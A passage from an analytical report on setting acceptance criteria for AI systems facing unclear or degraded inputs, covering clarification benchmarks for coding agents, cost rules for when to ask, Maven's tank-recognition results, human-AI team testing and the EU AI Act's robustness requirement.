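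Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, although the whole case was on the screen. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Real patients would probably leave out more, since nobody has written down their symptoms for them.

Incomplete messages explain only part of the gap. About 26 points of it arose between the complete case and the conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct. Participants were not good at picking the right one, and better questions from the model would not have fixed that.

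The models date from 2024, and stronger ones might ask better questions. The findings about simulated users should stay relevant longer. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and its results did not predict which cases people would find difficult. Laban and Hayashi also used a simulated user, and they expect real conversations to go worse than the simulated ones. A buyer can use simulated users to compare versions of a system cheaply, but should base acceptance on requests from real users, with their omissions left in.

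### Coding agents in 2026

If a chatbot guesses wrongly what a user wants, it gives a bad answer, but an *agent* (a model that carries out tasks by using other software) may act on the guess before anyone sees it.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents clarify a request before they write software. Its 100 tasks are based on real programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then has to write the software without further help. A task counts as a success only if the software passes every test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

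For two cheaper models, Li and colleagues also measured what the questions were worth.

| Model | No questions allowed | After questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna, (49 − 6)/(75 − 6), and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Agents' misunderstanding of the answers accounted for some of the rest. Across the nine models, agents gave wrong answers when questioned on 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. A real client would probably explain less well than the simulated one, because a second model checked each of the simulated client's replies for accuracy.

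*SWE-Clar* instructed its agents to ask, so it cannot show whether they would have done so unprompted. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) left that choice to the agents. Each of its 48 tasks had seven versions, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. The study ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls the model's input, for a total of 20,160 runs.

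| What the request left unclear | Finished the task | Respected the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

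The figures in the middle rows are low partly because some agents sensibly stopped to ask questions. Nobody replied, so those attempts counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimate that success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% if every question had received a full answer.

In the last row, by contrast, agents finished as often as with complete information but broke a restriction they hadn't been told about. It is harsh to blame them for that, and the 0% is partly a result of the design. But answering their questions would have raised it only to about 3%, because they seldom asked any. Unlike a missing goal, a missing restriction doesn't stop the work, so the agent has no sign that anything is missing. The buyer should therefore write the restrictions into the system's standing instructions rather than rely on the agent to ask.

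GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led the five models on tasks with complete information but came fourth and fifth on unclear ones, and giving the models credit for asking questions did not change that order. How often agents asked questions also varied by harness, from 8.5% to 10.7% of unclear runs in three harnesses to 26.6% in the fourth. A result for the model alone may not carry over to the whole product, so a buyer has to test the product itself.

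Current agents still perform worse when requests lack information, and results on complete requests still do not show which model handles unclear ones best. It is less certain that reasoning training harms the strongest models, because all the direct comparisons used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Whether the public now gets better medical advice from newer models is also unknown.

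### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asked about every possible doubt would be unbearable, so the criterion needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong guess and A the cost of asking. Guessing costs pC on average. Asking costs A, provided that the reply settles the matter. The assistant should therefore ask when

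pC > A, or p > A/C.

Suppose a question costs the travel company £2 in staff time.

| Request | Chance that the guess is wrong | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train to Leeds, no date given | 90% | £60 | £54 | Ask |
| Non-refundable flight to Birmingham, for someone in London | 1% | £400 | £4 | Ask |
| The same flight with free cancellation | 1% | £20 | £0.20 | Book |
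| Seat on a short flight, no preference given | 50% | £1 | £0.50 | Choose one |

The assistant should ask about the flight to Birmingham even though it is 99% sure, but it should not ask about the seat even though it has no idea. Labeling a request "ambiguous" is therefore not enough to determine the right response. The assistant can also lower C by stating its assumption while the employee can still cancel, for example "I've booked Birmingham, England".

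A reply does not always resolve the ambiguity, so if the assistant would still be wrong with probability q after asking, it should ask when (p − q)C > A. Asking also delays some tasks more than others. An agent that gets stuck at 7 p.m. may have to wait until morning for a reply, so it should carry on with the steps it can easily undo and ask before any step it can't. Asking which files to delete is no use after the agent has deleted them, so for long tasks testers should record when the agent asks as well as how often, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) does.

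In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether agents follow the rule. They gave five combinations of model and harness 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old code branches. Each job came in 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared live system.

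If a mistake on a live system would do 100 times as much harm, an agent should tolerate only a hundredth of the uncertainty. But the agents acted almost as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%). They asked more often when the target was unclear, but still far too rarely. Among runs in which an agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the request named the target fully, compared with 75.1% when the wording was vaguest. At the higher rate, guessing makes sense only if asking a question is more than three quarters as bad as making the mistake. The models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest agents may be more careful. A buyer can check this by including the same request at low and high stakes in the acceptance test.

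The rule also depends on the assistant's estimate of p, the probability that its guess is wrong. If a wrong guess costs £100 and a question costs £2, the assistant should ask when p is above 2%. If it estimates p at 1% when the true value is 10%, it will guess, at an average cost of £10 instead of £2.

### Paired limits

As with selective risk and coverage, the criterion needs two limits: a minimum rate of asking or abstaining on unclear requests and a maximum rate on clear ones. The best test uses pairs of requests, such as "Book me a flight to Birmingham on Friday" and the same request with "England" added. Both requests have the same topic and difficulty, so an assistant cannot pass by asking whenever someone mentions a flight. 200 such pairs might give the results below, assuming each assistant handles the clear requests correctly when it does not ask.

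| Assistant | Asks on unclear requests | Asks on clear requests | Handles both halves of the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Asks with judgement | 92% | 4% | 88% |

The first three all respond correctly to exactly half of the individual requests, so an overall accuracy figure could not tell them apart.

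The company could require the travel assistant to respond with the right kind of question, correction or refusal to at least 90% of unclear requests for each of the four problems. It could also allow needless questions on at most 5% of clear requests. "Could you tell me more?" should not count as the right kind of question, because it does not identify what needs clarifying. An assistant can ask the right question and still book the wrong train, so the tester should then answer the question and check the booking.

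Even asking questions about 5% of clear requests may be too many. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are unclear, an assistant exactly at both limits asks 45 useful questions and about 48 needless ones. Lowering the limit on clear requests to 1% reduces the needless questions to about 10. Too many needless questions may lead people to ignore the useful ones, as with needless handovers in a car. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests may have been unnecessary.

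Researchers often combine the two rates in one score. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of precision P, the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall R, the share of the gaps that its questions uncover:

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, prevents an agent from scoring well by asking constantly. But an agent with 90% precision and 60% recall gets the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses 40% of the gaps and the second only 10%. Setting separate minimums for precision and recall lets the buyer decide which weakness is acceptable.

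The balance also matters in training. Gu and colleagues' main reward gives a model 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question or correctly answering an answerable one, −1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and 0 for any unsupported or wrong answer. Suppose a model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability u, and gets 90% of answerable questions right. Abstaining then scores u − (1 − u) on average and answering scores 0.9(1 − u), so abstaining scores higher only if u is above 1.9/2.9, or 66%. This threshold may suit a homework helper, but a dog owner needs a much lower one. To lower it to 10%, the developer would have to deduct about 16 points for each unsupported answer.

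The test must also use the same instructions and harness as the product in daily use. *LHAW* (2026), another test of agents, warns them that the task "may be missing critical information" and tells them to ask for it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a well-written instruction of this kind can raise abstention considerably. If the seller adds such an instruction for the test, it must stay in the product, and responses to the clear requests will show whether it causes needless questions.

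### When annotators disagree about what is unclear

A seller whose system fails such a test may object, with some justification, that people disagree about which requests are ambiguous, so the pass mark depends on who labelled them. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked people to judge whether questions were answerable, participants did better than chance, but in mathematics they recognised answerable questions more accurately than unanswerable ones. The researchers also excluded 43 of 126 participants for failing an attention check.

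The company can avoid much of the problem by asking annotators what a request means instead of whether it is ambiguous. Suppose ten employees annotate the request "Book me a hotel for next Friday", sent on a Wednesday. Six think it means the Friday two days away, and four think it means the Friday after that. All ten may consider the request clear, so asking them whether it is ambiguous would not uncover their disagreement.

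Their answers also give an estimate of p. If the assistant chooses the more popular reading, it is wrong about 40% of the time. If a wasted night costs £120 and a question costs £2, the average costs are as follows.

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Ask which Friday | £2 |
| Book the Friday in two days' time | 0.4 × £120 = £48 |
| Book the Friday after | 0.6 × £120 = £72 |

The tester can score each response by how much more it costs than the cheapest one, so the item doesn't need a "clear" or "ambiguous" label. This also largely answers the objection, because annotators' disagreement matters most for borderline requests, where pC is close to A and asking and guessing cost nearly the same. If the true p for a request is 1% or 2.5%, guessing costs £1.20 or £3, compared with £2 for asking, so the wrong choice adds at most £1. If the company prefers a simple pass or fail, it can accept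 either response on borderline requests and apply the two limits to the rest.

Annotators sometimes disagree because they read a request carelessly. To check for this, the company can show them the other reading and ask whether a sensible colleague could have meant it. Those who misread the request will usually say no, but people will accept the other reading if the request is really ambiguous. Annotators should also see whatever context the assistant will have, such as the employee's home city and past bookings.

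Agreement among a few annotators doesn't rule out rare readings. If ten annotators all agree, up to 26% of people could still read the request differently, at 95% confidence. In the hotel example, asking is worthwhile once p exceeds 1.7%, and ruling out a p that high would take about 180 annotators in full agreement. When mistakes are expensive, the company should require the model to ask whenever one annotator finds a second reading and someone who knows the work confirms that it is reasonable.

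People can also disagree about whether a response counts as asking. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to judge this, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. If such a judge mislabels 12% of each kind of response, an assistant that asks on 90% of unclear requests will appear to ask on only about 80% (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12) and fail. Staff should check the judge's labels by hand, at least for every response that counts against the seller and a sample of the others.

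## Military testing under degraded conditions

In a war, the enemy has a reason to make an AI system's input worse, unlike the drivers, patients and travellers in the earlier cases. It hides its vehicles, jams radio links and attacks in whatever weather suits it. Armies also have few real pictures of an enemy they have not yet fought.

### Maven and the tanks

Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 with software for recognising objects in drone video. York (2024), in *NYT*, cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's rate dropped to 30%.

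The drop is hard to interpret without a figure for soldiers in snow. Their lead over Maven would have grown from 24 points to 54 if snow did not affect them, but shrunk to 12 if it halved their accuracy. The figures also leave out false alarms. Software that finds 60 of 100 tanks but also labels 60 tractors as tanks is wrong in half of its detections. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven.

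Manson told The Wire China that even after the software worked well enough in deserts, its accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software also could not distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so it was no use for assessing damage.

A sharp satellite image of a tank in snow may differ from a model's training images without being degraded, in which case the remedy is new training data rather than a better camera. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the US military collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and that its suppliers retrained their models overnight. The models' scores then began to recover, which suggests that unfamiliar images had caused much of the drop.

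The recovery still took time, and the first days of a war may decide its outcome. A military buyer could therefore add a *recovery time* to the criterion. For example, the seller might have to bring accuracy in unfamiliar terrain back to 80% within a week, using at most 5,000 new pictures. The testers should choose the terrain without telling the seller in advance. They should also test on different vehicles from those in the new training pictures, because a model retrained on one convoy may recognize little else.

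Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, found no public figures newer than those from 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has since closed, widened or reversed.

Manson reports some later results but gives no percentages. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff software that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Such a demonstration shows that the software can work but does not measure how often it does. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted, and that on a boat with a single camera, one drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. In that case, a second lens might help more than a better model.

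### An opponent who chooses the conditions

The delivery company could weight its detector's miss rates by how often each condition occurs, because pedestrians don't choose when to cross based on what the detector handles badly. A military opponent can change the weights by choosing the conditions in which it attacks. Suppose software misses 5% of vehicles in clear daylight, 10% at night and 60% behind smoke, and these conditions made up 70%, 25% and 5% of the army's exercises. The overall miss rate is 9%. If the opponent learns about the weakness and uses smoke in half of its attacks, the rate rises to about 33%, and if it uses smoke in all of them, to 60%.

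An opponent who can choose the conditions can always raise the overall miss rate to that of the worst condition. The criterion therefore needs a minimum detection rate for each condition that an opponent can easily produce or wait for, however rare it was in training exercises.

This also gives armies a better reason for secrecy than Tesla had, since an opponent could use a published table of miss rates to choose when to attack. That doesn't justify withholding the figures from the commanders who use the software or the legislators who pay for it.

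DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, describes live tests across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible". The office wants to fill some of the gaps with simulation, provided that testers keep comparing the simulations' predictions with physical tests. Testers may have no physical results for that comparison when nobody can stage the conditions, such as interference from an enemy's newest jammer.

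### The evaluation harness: what the Pentagon requested

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, sought proposals for an *evaluation harness*, software that runs AI systems through tests and scores the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is its partner in the programme, MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* quotes the requirement that the harness simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment".

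Tests need to be reproducible because two systems are comparable only if their links fail at the same moments and for the same length of time. The solicitation describes the network conditions as "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited", and a tester could write a separate test for each.

| State of the link | Possible effect on the input | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | No new data, and no access to a model on a distant server | Whether people can finish the task without it |
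| Degraded | Heavily compressed or corrupted pictures | Accuracy at each level of compression |
| Intermittent | Data that arrive late | Whether the system shows how old each position is |
| Limited | Room for only some of the data feeds | Which feeds the system drops first |

Late data are especially dangerous because they look perfect. If a position report arrives ten minutes late, a lorry travelling at 40 km/h is 6.7 km from where the screen shows it. Old information can do great harm without any fault in the AI. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far on a US strike that killed 156 people at an Iranian school points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a discrete AI error.

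Snow, smoke and sea spray affect a picture before it enters the network, so network tests would not have revealed Maven's trouble with snow. The benchmarks would have to add these conditions separately.

The Defense Innovation Unit also wanted a method for building benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, these should resist gaming, have clear scoring criteria and use open models to establish a fair baseline. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, adds that they should establish what counts as a good score. The pass marks would therefore be set later, as part of the benchmarks. Open models are convenient baselines because anyone can rerun them, but a system that beats one is not necessarily good enough to replace an analyst.

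Proposals were due by 24 March. By early December there was no public sign of a contract award or a finished benchmark. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon still relied on vendors' own benchmarks and could not independently measure whether Maven had improved. The solicitation is good evidence of what officials think is missing, but not of how anyone tests today.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

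The harness should also compare people alone, AI alone and the two as a team. Peck quotes the aim of finding out whether teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". They may not, because a person can accept the software's mistakes as well as correct them.

The 2024 tank figures show how much this matters. The table's 70% figure for soldiers' accuracy in snow is an assumption, because no real figure is public.

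| Who identifies the tank | Ordinary conditions | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 84% | 70% |
| AI alone | 60% | 30% |
| Team, if the soldier accepts every AI answer | 60% | 30% |
| Team, if the soldier accepts half unchecked and ignores the AI on the rest | 72% | 50% |
| Team, if it is right whenever either member is | 94% | 79% |

The last row is a best case because it assumes that the soldier and the AI make mistakes independently and that the soldier always knows which of them is right. In snow, the same team could be 9 points better than the soldier alone or 40 points worse, and a buyer cannot find out which by testing only the AI.

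Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Testers can measure unchecked acceptance by planting errors, for example by showing an operator 50 wrong labels among several hundred ordinary ones and counting how many the operator accepts. They should do this at the speed of real operations. Officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes exercises in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

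CSIS argues that the platform can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement, because people still validate the AI's labels. The exercise result supports the claim about speed and staffing, but it does not show whether people still catch errors at that speed. Planting errors in an exercise could test this. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

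In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite a Pentagon task force's finding that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions stopped holding. More careful operators would not have solved that problem, so a team test should also check whether the screen gives people enough information to disagree with the system.

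The test should also include a sudden loss of the AI. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven's platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. If the connection to Maven fails, a team may have neither the old tools nor recent practice working without Maven. Testers should measure how well people perform without the AI using teams in that situation, not analysts who do the job by hand every day.

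### Guidance without pass marks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. It lists requirements as one of the main difficulties, because they are often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". A requirement to "recognise tanks in all weathers" would be an example. The department also acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

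Several of the methods the guidebook recommends are useful when inputs are bad. Boundary testing looks for the severity at which a system starts to fail. In adversarial testing, someone plays the opponent. Runtime assurance typically uses a simpler, more predictable program to monitor the main one and take over if the main one leaves safe limits. The guidebook also covers testing after acceptance, which matters if an opponent changes tactics.

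However, the guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". It covers a drone boat that uses Maven's recognition software to steer, but appears not to cover the same software on an analyst's screen, even if the analyst uses it to choose targets.

*Measuring Robustness* is a British discussion card for defence project teams, produced in collaboration with the government's defence laboratory, Dstl. It recommends testing systems under "degraded inputs, environmental noise, or ambiguous conditions" and retesting them as they or their surroundings change. Systems should have a response ready for unexpected situations, such as switching to a safe mode or referring the problem to a human operator.

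Responses to degraded conditions need care when an opponent can cause those conditions. A drone with a jammed link cannot refer decisions to its operator. If it always flies home when it loses contact, an opponent can stop it simply by jamming the link. If it continues and attacks based on poor information, it may hit the wrong people. The project therefore has to decide in advance what the drone may do without a link, and test that behaviour with the link cut. For example, it could let the drone keep taking pictures but not release a weapon.

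The card gives no numerical threshold. It cites the UK principle that a system must perform "within acceptable performance parameters", which leaves each project to define "acceptable". The American guidebook is not a directive, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the Pentagon's testing guidance is generally optional. Any threshold that binds a seller therefore usually comes from the programme's own requirements or contract. Letting each programme set its own threshold is reasonable, since a mine detector and a supply drone need different ones, but it also allows a programme under time pressure to set a low threshold or none at all.

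### What auditors found

Binding policy also has gaps. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked all four. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. The audit covers weapons in general, but the gaps probably matter more for AI, because the results of a single test at the end soon go out of date.

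The Pentagon has been cutting independent oversight of testing. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered further cuts to test oversight, too late for GAO to assess their effects. DOT&E presents the changes as a chance to remove duplication by combining data from contractors' tests, government tests and early field use. Combining data can save a lot of time, but a contractor's test may have used easier conditions, so each result needs a record of the test conditions and their severity.

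### Field first or test first

Supporters of fast fielding argue that if an opponent uses AI to act faster, an army that waits for complete tests may lose before the tests are finished. GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, which is far too long for software that changes every few months. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that requires it to start using leading AI models within 30 days of release, and gave a new board the power to waive testing rules not set by law.

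They also argue that use in the field is the best test. Maven's first users, special forces in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. It improved with a contractor's help, and during one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed Maven's platform through a series of exercises. Nobody could have trained the software on Russian tanks driving to Kyiv before the tanks set off.

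Some members of the Maven team also argue on moral grounds that better recognition would prevent attacks on civilians and friendly troops. One told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but it did worse than humans in the 2024 tank figures.

Kane and Chaudhry want testing first, but they would let new models onto military networks with a provisional security approval, because the usual 12 to 18 months makes no sense for software that changes so often. They would not relax the separate check of whether a system does what its vendor claims. A model that has never shown its accuracy against human analysts, they write, "has no business in a targeting cell". They also argue that testing speeds up adoption, because commanders avoid tools they don't trust. The special forces' decision to unplug Maven can be used as evidence for this argument or for the opposite one.

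The case for fielding first is weakest on monitoring, which works only if someone learns which outputs were wrong. In a war this is often impossible. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody knows how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the 2026 campaign against Iran, although the US struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Monitoring also finds errors only after they happen. If 5% of 1,000 daily targets were wrong, a fault that took a week to notice would produce 350 wrong targets.

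The case for testing everything before deployment fails because some conditions will exist only once a war has begun, and because a long test of one version provides little evidence about how the next will perform.

The best arguments for speed support early use in exercises, and in the field where a mistake would do little harm, but not relying on untested output to choose what to bomb. An army could accept a system condition by condition, for example in deserts but not yet in snow. In conditions it has not yet accepted, it could run the software on live data but hide the labels until analysts have made their own judgement. This *shadow mode* would let the army compare the system with people, which monitoring otherwise doesn't do, though it would take up analysts' time. Each new version would first have to pass a fixed set of automated tests, and major changes would also require longer trials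 of human-AI teams.

The thresholds should also depend on who else might be in the area. Manson told Bateman that officers expect to accept more recognition errors in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave than in a city. That is defensible if testers have checked that the ships have left and that the software does not mistake the army's own boats for the enemy's.

Someone independent has to run these tests. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for military AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. A Senate bill from October would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors' reports would help, but they cannot replace tests in which someone other than the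 contractor sets the conditions, such as the weather.

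## The EU AI Act's robustness requirement and proposals to put numbers on it

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike most of the Pentagon's testing guidance, but it also doesn't specify how well a system has to perform. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, high-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates loan applicants, and safety components of products such as surgical robots.

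### What Article 15 requires

Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Some applicants photograph their CV in poor light, leave out dates or give a job title with two meanings. Article 15 does not mention blur, gaps or ambiguity, though all three plausibly count as errors or inconsistencies. It also does not specify which of them to test, how severe they should be, or what share of such CVs the software must read correctly. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the figure the employer sees there may come entirely from clean CVs.

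Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, comes closer to a rule for bad inputs. It suggests "fail-safe plans" that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries" (quoted in a robustness guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, 2025). The system would detect degradation and then abstain. The CV reader, for example, could pass an illegible CV to a person. However, a recital only helps to interpret the law, and the provider would still have to set the boundaries.

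### Fixed deadlines, missing standards

These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, amendments known as the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the CV reader, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards became available, but the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final text dropped this link, so the deadlines hold even if the standards are not ready.

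The Act relies for its technical detail on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but those who do are presumed to meet the requirements the standards cover.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reports that the Commission attributes much of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional fast track, in which they skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well. They then leave comments from the consultation for the next edition, so an objection that a standard lacks thresholds might come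 too late to change the first.

By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had been published. The robustness standard is well behind other parts of its series. The part on logging entered public consultation in May, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and the German standards body, DIN (2026), offers a September draft of the part on human oversight. For robustness, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry gives only a project start date of 4 August 2026. The planned standard on accuracy is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to contain a pass mark for systems that read CVs.

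ISO (2025), an international draft, shows what a robustness standard might look like. It would require developers of neural networks to specify the disturbances they expect, define thresholds and justify them in their documentation. They would have to test each part of the operating envelope against its own threshold, and test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. These rules are sensible, but they let developers choose the threshold values.

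The draft also lets developers start without a threshold, provided they define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A company could find that its software reads 83% of blurred CVs, then set the threshold at 80% and pass the formal test later, which defeats the purpose of an acceptance criterion.

Until the standards arrive, providers can use guides such as AESIA's, which is not binding. One of its examples is a system that detects false complaints. The worse error is to label a true complaint false, because nobody then deals with it properly. To test the system, the provider replaces 5% of the words in each complaint at random and checks whether the label changes. The 5% sets only how much each complaint is altered, so the provider still has to decide how many changed labels are too many. Random words also poorly imitate the flaws in real complaints, in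 which people misspell words and leave out facts.

### Standards for each field

Tamponi and colleagues want standards that fit each use. They compare two medical systems that use neural networks to detect disease in images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples and was tested against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays and was trained on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested on American ones. A single standard test would probably have missed the main concern for one of the two systems. But a test designed for one use can also leave out an obvious problem. Neither study tested ordinary blur or poor exposure, which a hospital could easily encounter with both systems.

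They propose a general standard that would define shared terms and principles, and standards for each field that would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute methods and experience.

The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies supports this approach. In it, the Commission asks for verifiable specifications, with at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. But the Commission's own research centre prefers a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both that general and that clear, and the ISO draft suggests they are right.

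For the CV reader, the repository might recommend a test with phone photographs without necessarily setting a maximum error rate. Its recommendations would reflect widely accepted good practice, so if most providers accept 80% accuracy on photographs, that could become good practice, however much the errors harm applicants. The companies that contribute methods also have an interest in tests they can pass.

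### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority set two numbers before any test. The first, δ, is the highest acceptable probability of failure. The second, ε, is the range of disturbances to which this limit applies, such as a given amount of glare or sensor noise. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate within ε is no higher than δ.

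The test uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA for single inputs and gRoMA for a whole category. For a system that recognises pedestrians, it works as follows:

1. The tester takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed versions of it within ε.
2. For each version, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. A statistical test, the Anderson-Darling test, checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the tester rescales them with a Box-Cox transformation and checks again.
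4. From the fitted curve, the tester calculates the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer exceeds a set threshold.
5. The tester repeats this for a random sample of pedestrian pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

Suppose the confidence in "no pedestrian" averages 0.20 over 1,000 versions of one picture, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a confidence above 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average, (0.50 − 0.20)/0.08, so a normal distribution gives a failure probability of about 1 in 11,000. The method can produce this estimate even if none of the 1,000 versions failed, but the estimate then depends on the tail of the distribution, where the tester has no data.

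The assumption of normality therefore matters a great deal, and it often fails for language models when the tester adds typing errors. The estimates can still be close. In one exhaustive check, the estimated robustness was 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is harmless if δ is 5%. But Levy and Perl's main example uses aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per hour, and the error is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

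If the scores are not normal even after rescaling, Levy and Perl offer two fallbacks. The first is to narrow ε to disturbances that do produce normal scores and mark the rest as uncertified. For a language model, this might mean replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. But applicants make typing errors, so the narrower certificate could leave out the errors that made the test necessary. The second fallback is to count the failures over every possible input within ε. This needs no assumption about the scores, but the computation grows exponentially and is currently infeasible for networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

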